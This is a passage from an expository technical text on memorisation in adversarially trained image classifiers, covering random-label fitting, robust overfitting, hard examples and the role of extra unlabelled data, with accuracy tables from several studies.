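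Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network could correctly classify its whole training set under attack but only 47% of test images, a gap of about 50 percentage points. The average memorisation score equals the generalisation gap for accuracy under attack too, so an average training image was about 50 points more likely to withstand an attack because the network had trained on it. For accuracy on unaltered images, the corresponding figure in Sanyal and colleagues' networks was below 5 points. By this measure, adversarially trained networks memorise a great deal about how to classify attacked versions of their own training images.

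### Random labels under adversarial training

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) examines how far such memorising can go by repeating the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues with adversarial training. The networks had to give each CIFAR-10 image its random label, even when an attacker changed each pixel value by up to 8/255.

Standard adversarial training with PGD attacks failed to converge, and changing the architecture, the optimiser or the number of attack steps didn't help. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, reached nearly 100% training accuracy both with and without attacks. Its loss is

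$$L(f(x),y)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where f(x) is the set of class probabilities for x, and KL measures how much an attack changes them. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

For about the first 25 passes over the data, TRADES networks became more accurate on the randomly labelled, unaltered images but not on attacked ones. Standard adversarial training has no separate term for unaltered images, so it must learn the random labels from attacked images from the beginning. Dong and colleagues attribute its failure to fit those labels to unstable gradients. A tiny change in the weights can change which attack is worst, which may make the gradient jump. When they began with the loss on unaltered images and gradually replaced it with the loss on attacked ones, standard adversarial training fitted the random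 labels too.

Training therefore failed to converge because of an optimisation problem, not because the network lacked capacity or because memorising and robustness are incompatible. A network that has learned random labels is still useless on new images, however well it resists attacks on its training images.

This also suggests another explanation for the MNIST result with 15% random labels. Adversarial training may have missed 994 of the random labels because they were slow or difficult to fit. If so, longer training or a different loss might have fitted more. Dong and colleagues found that weight decay, dropout and data augmentation made little difference to whether TRADES could memorise.

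### Robust overfitting

With true labels, memorising under adversarial training has a measurable cost. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially for up to 200 passes over the data, reducing the learning rate after 100 and 150. Adversarial test error fell to 43.2% just after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This is robust overfitting. It occurred on every dataset they tried:

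| Dataset | Change allowed per pixel value | Lowest adversarial test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

When perturbations were limited by Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, the rise on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 28.4% to 31.1%. In ordinary training, by contrast, test error usually keeps falling, or at least does not rise, long after a network has fitted its training set.

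The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop training a ResNet18. Its adversarial test error was 46.9%, almost the lowest value reached at any point in training. None of the usual treatments for overfitting did better when training ran to the end. An L2 penalty gave 55.2% and an L1 penalty 53.0%. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, gave 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, gave 49.1%. Much of the reported improvement of newer methods over standard adversarial training also disappeared when both were stopped early.

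Making the networks wider lowered both the best adversarial error reached during training and the error at the end, but the gap between them remained. Too much capacity is therefore a poor explanation for robust overfitting, as it is for vulnerability in general, and the overfitting came from training longer.

Dong and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels. An ordinary label gives one class a probability of 1, and adversarial training uses that same label for every permitted alteration of an image. If the image is already close to another class, a less certain label may be more accurate for some altered versions. The original label is right for the unaltered image but acts like label noise for its attacked versions, and the network memorises this noise late in training.

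Two observations fit this account. First, robust overfitting didn't occur when the attack budget was small, and with a small budget the original label still suits every attacked version of an image. Second, largely the same training images were hardest under attack for two networks trained from different random starts, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty lies in the images. But this doesn't show that the hard images have inappropriate labels.

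Dong and colleagues' proposed remedy is a better test. They kept a running average of the network's predictions for each image and penalised the network for moving away from that average, so it could stay uncertain about hard images. The penalty raised accuracy at the end of training from 44.9% to 54.8% under a PGD attack and from 41.8% to 49.6% under the stronger AutoAttack, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2 points. But the penalty smooths predictions for every image, so it changes more than memorisation.

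Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that robust overfitting resembles both ordinary overfitting and the sudden loss of robustness that can occur when adversarial training uses single-step attacks. Lin finds that in all three, networks memorise particular training patterns too strongly, which impairs generalisation.

### Hard examples

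If late memorising causes the damage, removing the images that a network can only memorise should help. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. They adversarially trained one network on all 50,000 images and another without the 5,000 hardest. Under attack, the first network classified nearly all of the hard images correctly, and the second almost none. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still did well on those images.

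Lee and colleagues then removed 10,000 images from adversarial training, choosing either the hardest or the easiest:

| Images removed | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing a fifth of the training images made the network slightly more robust, provided the removed images were the hardest ones. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, as the long-tail argument predicts. The benefit was smaller at smaller perturbation budgets. In a related comparison, removing the hardest 10% helped at budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 but did slight harm at 2/255.

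Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images. Ordinary training reached 77.6% test accuracy, almost as high as with the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training reached only 19.9%, and 8.7% under attack, which is worse than guessing. So the hard images contain patterns that generalise well to new images but fail under attack, which matches Ilyas and colleagues' description of non-robust features. An image may be hard for adversarial training because these features are the main evidence of its class, so a network that must not rely on them can only memorise the image.

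Replacing the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones lowered accuracy on unaltered images but barely changed accuracy under attack. Doing the same to the easiest images steadily lowered accuracy under attack. Paleka and Sanyal likewise found that wrong labels do less harm in the long tail.

Lee and colleagues also prove that adding hard examples to adversarial training lowers robustness, but their model assumes most of what it is meant to explain. In the model, hard examples have a feature that resists attacks on training images but fails on new ones, and they have no robust features. Their experiments only partly support this assumption.

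Their remedy is to make labels less certain in proportion to how hard each image is. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under a strong attack from 51.8% to 54.0%, with almost no loss on unaltered images. Making all labels less certain by the same average amount gave only 52.0%. Both versions use the same data and the same kind of penalty, so most of the gain seems to come from limiting how firmly the network fits the hard images. This is among the clearest evidence that memorising contributes to adversarial error, although the effect is only about 2 points.

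### Extra data and recent robust accuracy

If robustness needs more data, the extra images may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split adversarial error into a part for accuracy and a part for stability. A simple version is

$$\Pr[\text{wrong under attack}]\;\le\;\Pr[f(x)\ne y]+\Pr[\text{some } \delta \text{ within the budget gives } f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)]$$

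The last term doesn't contain the true label y, so a network can use unlabelled pictures to learn to keep its answers stable. Zhai and colleagues found that this improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pictures that an ordinary classifier had labelled, and with early stopping they reduced adversarial error on CIFAR-10 from about 47% to 40.2%. It was the only addition they tried that clearly improved on early stopping alone.

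More training data can widen the gap in ordinary test error between adversarially trained and standard models before the gap eventually narrows. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove this in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* for Gaussian data and for data with two-valued coordinates.

Researchers have also trained on pictures produced by generative models. Lee and colleagues cite that work as evidence that extra data helps adversarial training more than ordinary training. Their own 2026 comparison gives an idea of what several remedies achieve on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, all with the same wide ResNet architecture:

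| Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Smoothing in proportion to difficulty | 87.1% | 54.0% |
| The same, averaging the weights over training | 87.1% | 55.9% |
| TRADES with extra unlabelled images and the same smoothing | 84.4% | 57.8% |

These figures are meant for comparing methods and aren't record accuracies. Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of attack. On SVHN, the same smoothing appeared to raise accuracy by almost 24 points under PGD, but by only 7 under the stronger attack.

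### How much of the vulnerability memorising accounts for

Adversarial training can leave some wrong labels unfitted, but that may not be why the network becomes robust. The training also discards non-robust features and, as Sanyal and colleagues observed in two dimensions, produces more complicated boundaries with wider margins. They report that it makes networks more robust even when there is no label noise.

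At a budget of 8/255, an attacker can fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image. Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an adversarial error of about 51% at the end of training, after all the late memorising. Stopping before that memorising reduced the error to 43%. So adversarial training removed about half of the error despite heavy memorising, and avoiding the late memorising removed about another 8 points. This division is rough, because stopping early also halts whatever else the network would have learned.

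The 8 points also describe adversarially trained networks, which have to fit a whole region around each training image, whereas ordinary networks fit only the image itself. Xu and colleagues found that memorising atypical images did not harm an ordinary network's performance on typical ones. In adversarial training, hard examples did more damage at larger perturbation budgets, and robust overfitting disappeared at small ones. Memorising may therefore limit how robust adversarial training can make a network but not be the main reason ordinary networks are fragile.
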